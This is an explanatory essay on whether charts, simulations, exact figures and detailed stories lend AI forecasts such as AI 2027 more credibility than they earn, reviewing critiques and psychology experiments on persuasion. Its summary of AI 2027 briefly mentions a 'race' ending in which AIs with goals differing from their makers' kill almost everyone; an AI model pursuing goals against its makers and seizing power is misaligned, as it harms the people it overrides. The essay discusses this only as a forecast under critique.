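# Do Numbers and Models Give AI Scenarios More Authority Than They Have Earned?

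## What is the complaint, and when is a forecast's authority unearned?

A scenario narrative is a concrete story, with dates, of how events might unfold. Several such stories about artificial intelligence (AI) come with figures, charts, equations, computer simulations and technical appendices. Defenders of this material say it lets other people see and challenge a story's assumptions, while critics say it makes speculation look like science.

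The most detailed version of the critics' case is a long post by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, titled *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal argues that *AI 2027*, a widely read story about the arrival of superhuman AI, is a short story with a toy model attached that has been allowed to pass for rigorous research. A toy model is a deliberately simplified one, useful for trying out an idea. titotal accepts toy models and science-fiction sketches on their own, but objects to combining them and promoting the result as research. titotal objects most to people basing life decisions on it, which the post reports has happened.

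Most of the post examines code and equations, but the complaint is also about the forecast's effect on readers. In titotal's view, a casual reader may see the data and graphs and assume that the forecast rests on solid extrapolation, and the mixture of story and apparent rigour may explain why *AI 2027* spread. Inspecting the code cannot show whether readers made that assumption or why the forecast spread.

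Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, made a similar but not identical complaint. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he described a thriller "crafted to look like science", with clickable graphs and citations. Yet he called the appendix on dates thoughtful and found in it a decent argument that AI might reach superhuman skill at coding by 2027. He thinks the scenario persuades mainly through narrative technique. The story would be almost as persuasive without the appendix if Marcus is right, but much less persuasive if titotal is.

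Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn the scenario from "cool story to research-backed debate contribution", and complained that many people seemed to have missed them. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, his co-author Eli Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026) that he accepted some of titotal's specific criticisms and that the team had adjusted its model. But he rejected nearly all of the argument that such an exercise has little value.

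### The two documents

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on 3 April. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. The story begins in mid-2025 and advances a few months at a time, then month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AIs that take over its own research during 2027, China steals the leading model, and within about a year AIs surpass the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues, and AIs whose goals differ from their makers' kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it pauses long enough to adopt a safer design, and humanity survives.

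The story comes with five research supplements and simulation code. The supplements cover computing power, the date of superhuman coding, how quickly superintelligence follows, the goals the AIs might acquire, and security against theft. The AI Futures Project's *Research* page presents them as "the detailed research supporting these predictions". Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they had tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". They also called this "an impossible task" and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war.

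The other document is ten months older and has no simulation. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do the mental work people do, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Aschenbrenner had worked on a safety team at OpenAI and went on to found an investment firm. He based his argument on trend charts, and wrote that the claim only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph". The computing power that goes into leading models roughly triples each year, and more efficient algorithms add about as much again, so "effective compute" rises tenfold each year. Aschenbrenner then compared models to people of different ages. In four years, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, and he expected a jump of the same size in the next four.

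The conclusion of that argument depends on the growth rates, which are estimates of things that happened, and just as heavily on the school ages, which are an analogy. The main chart's caption does call its contents "rough estimates", and Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned readers at the time that the essay relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

### A model, a simulation and the year in the title

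A model here is a set of rules that turns input numbers, called parameters, into other numbers. Modelers may measure a parameter, fit it to data or guess it, and the arithmetic works the same way in each case.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 an AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and a job requires 64-hour tasks, which are six doublings away. If each doubling takes six months, the AI reaches 64-hour tasks in 36 months, at the start of 2028. The doubling time is the parameter, and nobody knows its true value, so the forecaster picks a range of plausible values, has a computer draw one at random, calculates the date, and repeats the process. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. Real simulations use thousands of draws, but this example uses nine.

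| Doubling time drawn | Runs | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | start of 2027 |
| 5 months | 1 | middle of 2027 |
| 6 months | 1 | start of 2028 |
| 8 months | 1 | start of 2029 |
| 10 months | 1 | start of 2030 |
| 14 months | 1 | start of 2032 |
| 20 months | 1 | start of 2035 |

Four of the nine runs land in 2027, more than in any other year, so 2027 is the mode, or most likely year. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here it is the start of 2028, the date of the fifth-earliest run. The median is later than the mode because progress can be slower than expected by many years but faster by only a few.

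The simulation also gives the forecaster no new information about how long a doubling takes. It converts an opinion about doubling times into an opinion about dates, which is useful because most people can't do the conversion in their heads. But if the forecaster had chosen a range of 8 to 20 months, no run would have finished before 2029, and the chart would have looked just as professional.

The "2027" in the title was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and it was earlier than his median. When the scenario came out, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as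 an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered possible. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page, "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told Filan that some readers had fixed on the exact year, partly because of the name.

### Three questions

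A claim has unearned authority when the numbers accompanying it lead readers to believe it more than those numbers justify. To tell whether a forecast has unearned authority, we need to answer three questions, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

1. *Does the material raise belief?* One would need to show people the same claim with and without the numbers and compare how far they believe it.
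2. *Does it carry information?* That takes an inspection of the model and its inputs and, once enough time has passed, a look at what happened.
3. *Can readers tell?* Here the test is whether people respond differently to good and bad backing.

The complaint holds only if numbers and models make readers believe a scenario more, and by more than the model's quality justifies. If charts don't change what readers believe, even a worthless model has added no authority. If readers recognize that a model is worthless and discount it, it does little harm. A fairly good model can still have unearned authority if readers change their minds more than it justifies.

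It is easy to confuse whether numbers make people trust a forecast with whether the forecast deserves that trust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to doing so in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves", but that people have a strong bias towards quantified estimates of risk because probabilities usually come from some grounded method. This explanation is plausible, since people who are right to trust the numbers in weather forecasts and insurance tables could extend that trust to a number that is only a guess. But Narayanan and Kapoor take the bias as known and focus on whether the estimates carry information.

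A forecaster can support a probability with a record of similar past cases, a theory reliable enough to calculate from, or personal judgment backed by a record of success. The essay argues that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI, which resembles nothing in the record. That argument applies only partly to *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, because both rest part of their case on measured trends in computing power or in what AI systems can do, and the past record of those trends can be checked.

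### What an appendix is worth unread

Readers who never open a forecast's appendix can still learn a little from the fact that it exists, because writing one takes work and invites correction, and someone with no support for a forecast has reason to avoid both. *AI 2027* shows plenty of this kind of effort. It reports about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and the AI Futures Project credits an outside group, FutureSearch, with independent forecasts.

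How much should that count for? Suppose that one forecast in ten is sound, meaning that its reasoning would survive a competent check. Suppose also that 60% of sound forecasts carry an appendix and that 40% of unsound ones do. These figures are invented. Among 1,000 forecasts, 100 are sound, and 60 of those have an appendix. The other 900 are unsound, and 360 of those have one. That makes 420 forecasts with an appendix, of which 60 are sound:

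60 / (60 + 360) = 1/7, or about 14%.

So seeing an appendix should raise a reader's confidence that a forecast is sound from 10% to about 14%. A reader who jumps to 50% is treating appendices as nine times as common among sound forecasts as among unsound ones. Confidence above 14% has to come from content that someone has examined, and that examination may also lower confidence below the original 10%.

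"Sound" in this example does not mean that the predicted event will happen. A sound forecast might give superhuman coding a one in five chance of arriving by 2027, and a reader who trusted the forecast completely should conclude that superhuman coding probably won't arrive by then.

An appendix also becomes weaker evidence of effort as appendices get easier to produce. If 60% of unsound forecasts had one, the same share as sound forecasts, the reader's estimate should stay at 10%.

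### Mathiness, and why institutions want numbers

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer called writing "mathiness" when it mixes words and symbols as real theory does but links them only loosely, so that the prose can claim more than the mathematics supports. Telling mathiness from real theory takes considerable effort, according to a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Some thoughts about economic exposition in math and words* (2018). Romer compared the problem to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad won't pay extra for good ones, so sellers stop offering them. Readers who can't tell theory from mathiness may similarly start to ignore both, leaving only whatever takes the least work to produce.

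Romer's own example, in *Illustrating Mathiness*, is an imaginary computer program. Few readers can follow the code, but its plain-English comments describe a search for prime numbers. It runs without error and prints the message that 17 is the largest prime. A friend who knows the language finds that the code only sorts a list. When challenged, the program's author replies that nothing in the code contradicts this. No line of the program is wrong, but a reader who trusted the comments has still learned something false.

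Titotal reported similar mismatches between the write-up of *AI 2027* and its code. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, published in the newsletter Future Scouting, applies Romer's term "mathiness" to the scenario. It says the scenario's presentation exploits the public's difficulty in telling modelling from speculation, but it offers no evidence about the public. Romer's idea gives a reason to expect that difficulty. It also provides a fairly exact test for a document, which is whether any sentence claims more than the calculation beside it supports. The idea doesn't show how many readers such a sentence misleads.

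A forecast can have unearned authority even if the forecaster doesn't want to mislead anyone. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter asked why public institutions rely on quantification. Part of the answer, which Porter (1996) gives in *Culture of Objectivity*, is that tacit knowledge works best inside tightly knit groups, while explicit and impersonal methods, especially numbers, suit audiences far outside them. Colleagues who have argued about AI for years can trade hunches because they know whose have been good, but a minister's adviser lacks that knowledge. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of *Trust in Numbers* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that trust in numbers sometimes depends less on how solid they are than on what experts and their clients need.

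That need remains when evidence is thin. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) observes that experts have little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and often offer a best-guess probability instead. An official who asks for a probability and gets one can put it in a memo, where "10%" looks the same whether it came from a long record of similar cases or from a hunch.

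## Do equations and charts make a claim more believable?

Psychologists have compared claims with and without scientific-looking additions, mostly in short texts such as summaries of research papers, advertisements for made-up drugs and explanations of how the mind works. In many of these experiments, the added material was deliberately irrelevant, so any extra belief it produced was unjustified. This makes the results easier to interpret than reactions to a real forecast, where people can disagree about whether the appendix is good enough to justify more confidence.

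### One meaningless equation

After moving from pure mathematics into social science, Kimmo Eriksson came to suspect that researchers there sometimes used mathematics to make their papers look more impressive. *The nonsense math effect* (2012) reports his test of that suspicion on 200 American adults. They were recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research.

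Everyone read the same two abstracts, the short summaries that open research papers. Both came from real, well-cited papers. One described how the Meriam, an island people in the Torres Strait, share the food they catch. The other described how a criminal record affects the chances of black and white job seekers in the United States. For half of the participants the first abstract ended with an extra sentence, and for the other half the second one did. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave its equation:

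TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf

It came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

Participants then rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted each person's rating of the abstract without the equation from their rating of the one with it. Someone who cares more about prisons than about turtle hunting would rate the two abstracts differently even without the equation. But each abstract included the equation for half of the participants, so such preferences roughly cancel in the average.

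| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and show roughly which true effects would fit the data. Overall, the equation added an average of 4.7 points. The gap varied between people with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the average gain was a little over a fifth of that.

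Eriksson's summary lists medicine among the fields where the effect did not appear, but with only 16 people, the medical result is compatible with either no effect or one larger than the humanities average. The evidence for no effect is better in mathematics, science and technology, although the study could have missed a gain of two or three points there too. Practice at reading research gave no protection, as people who had read more than 100 reports responded to the equation at least as strongly as those who had read between 10 and 100.

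No group in the experiment saw an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words, so the gain could have come from the equation, the phrase "mathematical model", or the longer abstract. The experiment also did not randomly assign people to study mathematics. People who choose technical degrees may differ in other ways, and Eriksson acknowledged that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields.

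The participants' responses also have a more charitable explanation. Under *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, a Language Log post by the linguist Mark Liberman, one commenter pointed out that abstracts often mention things that only the full paper explains. A reader could reasonably assume that the model would make sense in the full paper and that referees had checked it. Readers may assume the same about an appendix they haven't read. Liberman thought the experiment showed only that irrelevant mathematics sometimes impresses readers who don't understand it, not that this effect matters for how the public takes up science.

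The main limitation is that participants rated the quality of the research. Nobody asked them whether a criminal record hurts people's job prospects, and a person can think more highly of a study without becoming more convinced of its conclusion. The study also used only two abstracts and one equation, a small sample of the ways mathematics can appear on a page. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

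### The chart that stopped working

Two years later, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported a much larger effect, and they did ask about belief. Their paper, *Blinded with science*, describes three small experiments. In the first, 61 people read a paragraph about a new cold medicine, and half also saw a simple bar chart of figures already in the paragraph. According to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014), 96.6% of those who saw the chart believed that the medicine reduced illness, compared with 67.7% of those who saw only the text.

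In the second experiment, with 56 people, the text-only group read an extra sentence repeating the figures, so that both groups saw them twice. People who saw the chart and said they believed in science had the most confidence in the drug. In the third, 57 people read about a drug with or without its chemical formula. Those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, compared with 3.8 hours among those who didn't. In a passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource, Tal and Wansink concluded that readers take such elements "as a cue to the scientific nature of claims".

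Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart had instead helped people see how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking students, about half an hour later, by what percentage the drug reduced illness. Both groups did about equally well. But the answer, 20%, was in the text, and people can remember a number without understanding it.

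Dragicevic and Jansen reran the chart experiments with a better test of understanding. The drug in the second experiment cut illness from 83% of people to 63%. Participants imagined 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and estimated how many would still catch one with it. The right answer is 20 × 63/83, or about 15. The researchers expected the chart to raise both belief and understanding.

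| People | Illness without and with the drug | Chart's effect on belief | Error in understanding, chart ÷ no chart (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123, international | 87%, 47% | none found | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 164, international | 83%, 63% | none found | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 176, international | 83%, 63% | none found | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 160, United States | 83%, 63% | lower belief | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

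A ratio below 1 means people who saw the chart made smaller errors. Across all 623 participants, the chart probably improved understanding a little and very likely reduced persuasion.

In the first replication, 90% of people without the chart believed that the drug worked, compared with 87% of those with it, so there was little room for a chart to increase belief. That can't explain the results of the later replications, which used a nine-point scale with plenty of room at the top. The two studies differ most in the groups that saw no chart. That group's average belief was 4.7 out of 9 in Tal and Wansink's second experiment and 6.5 in the matching replication. The original gap may therefore be due more to unusually doubtful readers of plain text than to the effect of the chart. In Tal and Wansink's first experiment, the gap came from very few people, as 10 of the 31 without the chart said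 the drug didn't work, compared with 1 of the 29 with it.

Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why belief fell in the American sample. One guess was that a bar labelled "Control" reminded people that the figures came from a clinical trial, which might have had a small sample or poor controls, but this was based on a follow-up survey that only three people from the chart group answered. The finding about chemical formulas still depends on 57 people. Dragicevic and Jansen did not repeat that experiment, and FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any part of the original study.

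Journals have since retracted other papers by Wansink, and the total reached 15 in October 2018, The Cornell Daily Sun reported in *Food science researcher Brian Wansink faces two more retractions* (2018). A Cornell faculty committee concluded that he had falsified data, according to WSKG's *Cornell Finds Laboratory Head Falsified Data* (2018). Wansink admitted mistakes and poor record-keeping but denied fraud, in a statement covered by Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"* (2018).

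These findings don't settle whether the chart study was sound. Tal told Discover that he had designed, run and analysed it himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and got the same results (*Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, 2018). The journal had not retracted the paper by then. The failed replication is the stronger reason to discount the study, because reanalysing data from the same few dozen people can't show whether the effect would appear in others.

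Dragicevic and Jansen do, however, credit Pandey and colleagues (2014) with solid evidence that charts can persuade in some settings. In that study, charts were more persuasive than tables for people who were neutral or already favourable, but tables worked better for people who were opposed. The results could not show whether the charts conveyed more information or merely looked more convincing. The difference matters here because a chart that persuades people by making a fact clear is persuasive for a good reason.

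### Brain talk persuades, brain pictures barely

Psychologists have studied another kind of scientific decoration, irrelevant brain science, much more thoroughly. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, only restated the result. Some versions added that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain why people make the error.

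All three groups preferred the good explanations on average. The irrelevant sentence about the brain raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the sentence than without it. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives this account of the results.

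Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that a picture of a brain made readers agree more with a news article. The two findings became well known together, but this one held up less well. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten repeats of McCabe and Castel's experiment, with a total of 1,971 people. Participants read that brain scans can detect criminals, then said whether they agreed that scans could serve as a lie detector. In the original experiment, the picture had raised agreement by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. When the old and new data were combined, the estimate fell to 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

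Michael and colleagues then ran Weisberg's experiment five times, using bad explanations and 797 people, and found the effect again. Across these and the original data, irrelevant neuroscience in the text raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.23 to 0.57). They warned that this experiment and the one with pictures are not exact counterparts, because the news article in the picture experiment already discussed the brain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues later addressed that problem by comparing explanations with no neuroscience, with neuroscience text, and with both text and a picture. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) report in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* that the text helped and the picture added nothing.

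A sentence may succeed where a picture fails because it looks like part of the explanation. It appears to give a cause, while a picture of a brain beside an article about brains gives nothing a reader could mistake for one. Eriksson's equation also appeared in a sentence that promised further content. If this is right, the risk in a forecast comes less from its scientific appearance than from passages that seem to explain or derive a result but don't. However, none of these experiments tested that idea on equations.

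Later work supports the effect of text but shows its limits. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among lay people. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was, or how well they understood it, than when they judged how convincing it was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. It was also stronger when the same person saw material both with and without neuroscience. Eriksson's experiment had both features, since each person rated quality and compared an abstract containing the equation with one that lacked it. Its result may therefore overstate how much an equation sways someone who reads a single document and decides whether to believe it.

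Väth and colleagues also ran their own preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. They hoped for 1,000 participants and got 430. People with less education and expertise gave explanations higher ratings when irrelevant neuroscience was added, and this effect shrank as expertise grew. Experts rated bad explanations lower when they included it. But expertise didn't reliably help people tell good explanations from bad ones, and even some experienced academics gave high ratings to explanations that only repeated the finding they were supposed to explain.

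In the team's classroom exercise, which 887 biology and biochemistry students completed over 15 years, students rated a good explanation lower when it included the brain sentence. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rating was 0.28 with the sentence and 0.83 without it. The exercise used only one explanation topic, and results varied so much between years that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students. Most of the studies of equations and charts had far fewer participants than that.

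### References, and readers who trust science

The newer experiments most relevant to appendices tested the effect of references. O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) ran four preregistered experiments with 1,991 people in the United States. Participants read false claims, either that an invented virus was a bioweapon or that genetically modified organisms cause cancer. People who trusted science were more likely to believe and share a claim if it included scientific references.

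This work measured belief itself, in samples many times larger than Tal and Wansink's. The result also gives some support to their idea that trust in science makes people vulnerable to imitations of it, although Dragicevic and Jansen looked for the same pattern with charts and didn't find it. References may be a better signal than charts, because a citation implies that someone did a study the reader could look up, while a two-bar chart implies only that someone had two numbers. People who trust science have good reason to give weight to citations in general, but doing so misleads them when the citations don't support the claim.

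But a scientific presentation doesn't always help. The Conversation's *Using science to market cookies and other products meant for pleasure backfires with consumers* describes ten studies in which people were less likely to buy a product meant for pleasure when the seller said science had gone into developing it.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that people also judged longer explanations more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier work showing that people prefer explanations that give more causes or add an empty label. Length does not explain the whole neuroscience effect, because studies that controlled for length still found one. But it is a serious alternative explanation for Eriksson's result, and an obvious one for why a scenario with five research supplements might seem believable. Exact figures and vivid detail may have separate effects,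 which other experiments have tested.

### From an abstract to a scenario

The effects are modest. Eriksson's equation moved the average rating by about 5% of the scale, irrelevant neuroscience text by about 7%, and a brain picture by about 2%. The best evidence on simple charts suggests that they have no effect on belief or slightly reduce it. The rating scales measure different things, so this comparison is rough.

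None of these experiments tested whether a shift of 5% to 7% of the scale would carry over unchanged to probabilities. If it did, someone who gave superhuman coding by 2027 a 20% chance after reading only the story would give it 25% to 27% after seeing the equations. If the equations were worthless, that increase would be unearned authority, but it would not turn a sceptic into a believer. However, an average shift of five points could mean that every reader moved by five points, or that one in ten moved by fifty while the rest didn't move. Titotal's worry about people who base life decisions on *AI 2027* concerns the second pattern, which the averages from these studies can't rule out.

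Equations and charts are most likely to mislead readers who can't check them. A minister's adviser with a history degree who reads *AI 2027* resembles the people Eriksson's equation impressed, while a software engineer resembles those it didn't. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can follow a simulation's code may not know whether its inputs are plausible.

Readers' prior opinions also matter. The participants in the drug experiments had never heard of the medicine, whereas many readers come to a story about superhuman AI with strong views. In Dragicevic and Jansen's last experiment, the chart was less persuasive, relative to plain text, for people who already doubted that a drug company could make such a medicine. If the same holds for AI, charts would help least in persuading readers who already doubt the scenario.

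The greatest difference is that a scenario's quantitative material is usually relevant. Christian Jarrett, a psychology writer, made a similar objection to a study that added neuroscience to popular articles about education. The additions came from real research and arguably supported the articles' claims, so readers who gave those claims more credit weren't necessarily making a mistake. Nor are readers necessarily mistaken if a chart of measured computing power makes a scenario more believable to them. *Situational Awareness* argues largely from such charts, so removing them to see whether belief fell would also remove much of the argument. A fair test would need at least three versions of a scenario: one with sound backing, one with faulty backing that looks just as professional, and one with none.

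## Do exact figures and detailed stories make a forecast more believable?

Exact figures and vivid details narrow a claim, and a narrower claim is less likely to be true. If superhuman coding has a 24% chance of arriving in 2027, and every month is equally likely, it has a 2% chance of arriving in March. A reader who finds the March forecast more believable than the 2027 one has made a mistake, unless the exactness is a sign that the forecaster knows more.

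### Exact numbers sound confident

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether people take exact figures as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes their first experiment, in which volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers were whole numbers, such as 21 miles, and others had two decimal places, such as 20.85. Volunteers judged the people who gave the decimal answers to be more confident.

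The second experiment tested trust. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items using suggestions from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had suggested figures like $63 to those who had suggested figures like $60.

The preference for exact figures is often sensible, because someone who answers "63" has usually chosen not to round. When Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty, the more exact ones tended to be more accurate, and exactness carried information that people's own confidence ratings did not capture.

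No one makes that choice when a computer model produces the figure. In the earlier example of an AI six doublings away from a job, a forecaster who thinks each doubling takes "five or six months" might enter 5.3. The program multiplies by six and returns 31.8 months, which is late August 2027. The multiplication produces a specific month without adding to what the forecaster knows.

Not all readers find exact forecasts more believable. *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts* (2017) reports five experiments on forecasts such as a temperature rise of 3–4° or of 2–6°. Some people reasoned correctly that the wider range was more likely to contain the true figure. Others took a wide range as a sign of uncertainty and so associated it with a lower probability. The correct reasoning was somewhat more common when people could compare wide and narrow ranges side by side, and the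 mistaken reasoning was slightly more common when they saw only one. Most people read a scenario on its own, so they may be slightly more prone to the mistake. Exactness can also make a forecast less believable when readers doubt that anyone could know so much, as they well might with a date for superhuman AI.

### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. People who judge the combination more likely commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people commit it when they make forecasts. They asked 245 Canadian students, and 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Most of the people in Istanbul were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their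 work. For each event, one group saw only the outcome and another saw the outcome with a possible cause.

| Who | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
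| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that reduces the effect of very high answers. Adding an invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, so their professional experience did little to prevent the error.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. A diplomatic break would be quite likely if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and this raises people's estimate of both happening, even though the invasion itself is improbable. A scenario narrative is a long chain of causes and effects, so readers are prone to this error at every link.

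Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the result to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy*, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. He also answered the objection that people might have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Each person in Istanbul saw only one version, so nothing prompted that reading.

But the two estimates came from separate groups, so another explanation is possible. Forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, and someone who is reminded of a plausible route to an outcome can reasonably raise their estimate of it. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the estimate from the group that read the story was more accurate. The two averages are inconsistent, but they don't show which one was wrong. A detailed AI story could likewise alert some readers to a possibility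 they had overlooked while misleading others.

Some other errors in the study are harder to excuse. Tversky and Kahneman asked each student what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second. When the researchers asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead of what percentage, 25% made the error. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

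Forecasters could use counts to keep detailed stories from seeming more likely than they are. A simulation already produces counts of imagined futures, so a chart caption could report that an outcome occurred in 30 of 100 runs, and that it occurred together with a particular cause in 12 of those runs. Nobody has shown that this works for AI forecasts, but the counts might reduce readers' belief in a story to nearer the right level.

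### Ten steps at 80%

Even a story in which every step is likely can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

The chance that the story is right is already close to 50% after three steps. For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

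The steps in a real forecast are seldom independent. If AI progress is fast enough to make one milestone come early, the next will probably come early too. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a world where each step has a 98% chance of happening or one where each has a 62% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the full story has an 82% chance in the first world and less than a 1% chance in the second. The average is about 41%, nearly four times what it would be if the steps were independent.

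This defence applies only if 80% is the chance of each step considered alone. If it is the chance of each step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, it already accounts for the correlation, and the answer is 11% again. Critics who multiply a scenario's steps together to dismiss it, and those who defend it, should therefore say which kind of probability they are using.

A kind of future can also be more likely than any single story that illustrates it. Suppose five stories each have an 11% chance, no two can both come true, and all end with superhuman AI by 2030. Then superhuman AI by 2030 has at least a 55% chance. An author can legitimately tell one of the five in detail, but readers need to know which details are predictions and which, like the company name OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, stand in for a range of possibilities.

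Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by scenarios favours an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A chip shortage, a war, a new law and an unexpected technical obstacle might each seem too unlikely to build a scenario around, yet together they could make delay the most likely result. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on probabilities, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate those probabilities.

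### Stories against statistics

Researchers on persuasion have often compared narratives with statistics, mainly in messages about health. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than narratives did, but narratives had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives raised both people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances.

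If these results carry over to AI, a story could make readers feel threatened or change their plans without doing much to convince them that its dates are right. This would bear on titotal's worry about people who base life decisions on *AI 2027*. But the average effects can be very small. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063 between narrative and persuasion, or about 0.4% of the variation in people's responses. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones didn't.

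Most of the messages in this research were short, and the studies compared narrative with statistics, whereas a scenario with an appendix contains both.

### A story with a probability attached

The closest test of exact figures combined with detailed stories is Dieckmann (2007), *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, in which 305 people in Oregon read a simulated intelligence report about a possible terrorist attack in Washington. The report gave the chance of an attack either as a figure (5% or 20%) or as a roughly matching phrase ("highly unlikely" or "fairly unlikely"). Half of the participants saw only a summary, and the other half also read a narrative account of the evidence.

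Adding a narrative to the forecast raised the perceived risk about as much as raising the stated chance from 5% to 20%. It also made the forecast seem more useful and the analyst more knowledgeable and trustworthy. Forecasts with numbers also tended to get higher ratings on all three than forecasts that used only words. But people appeared to pay less attention to the stated probability when the forecast included a narrative.

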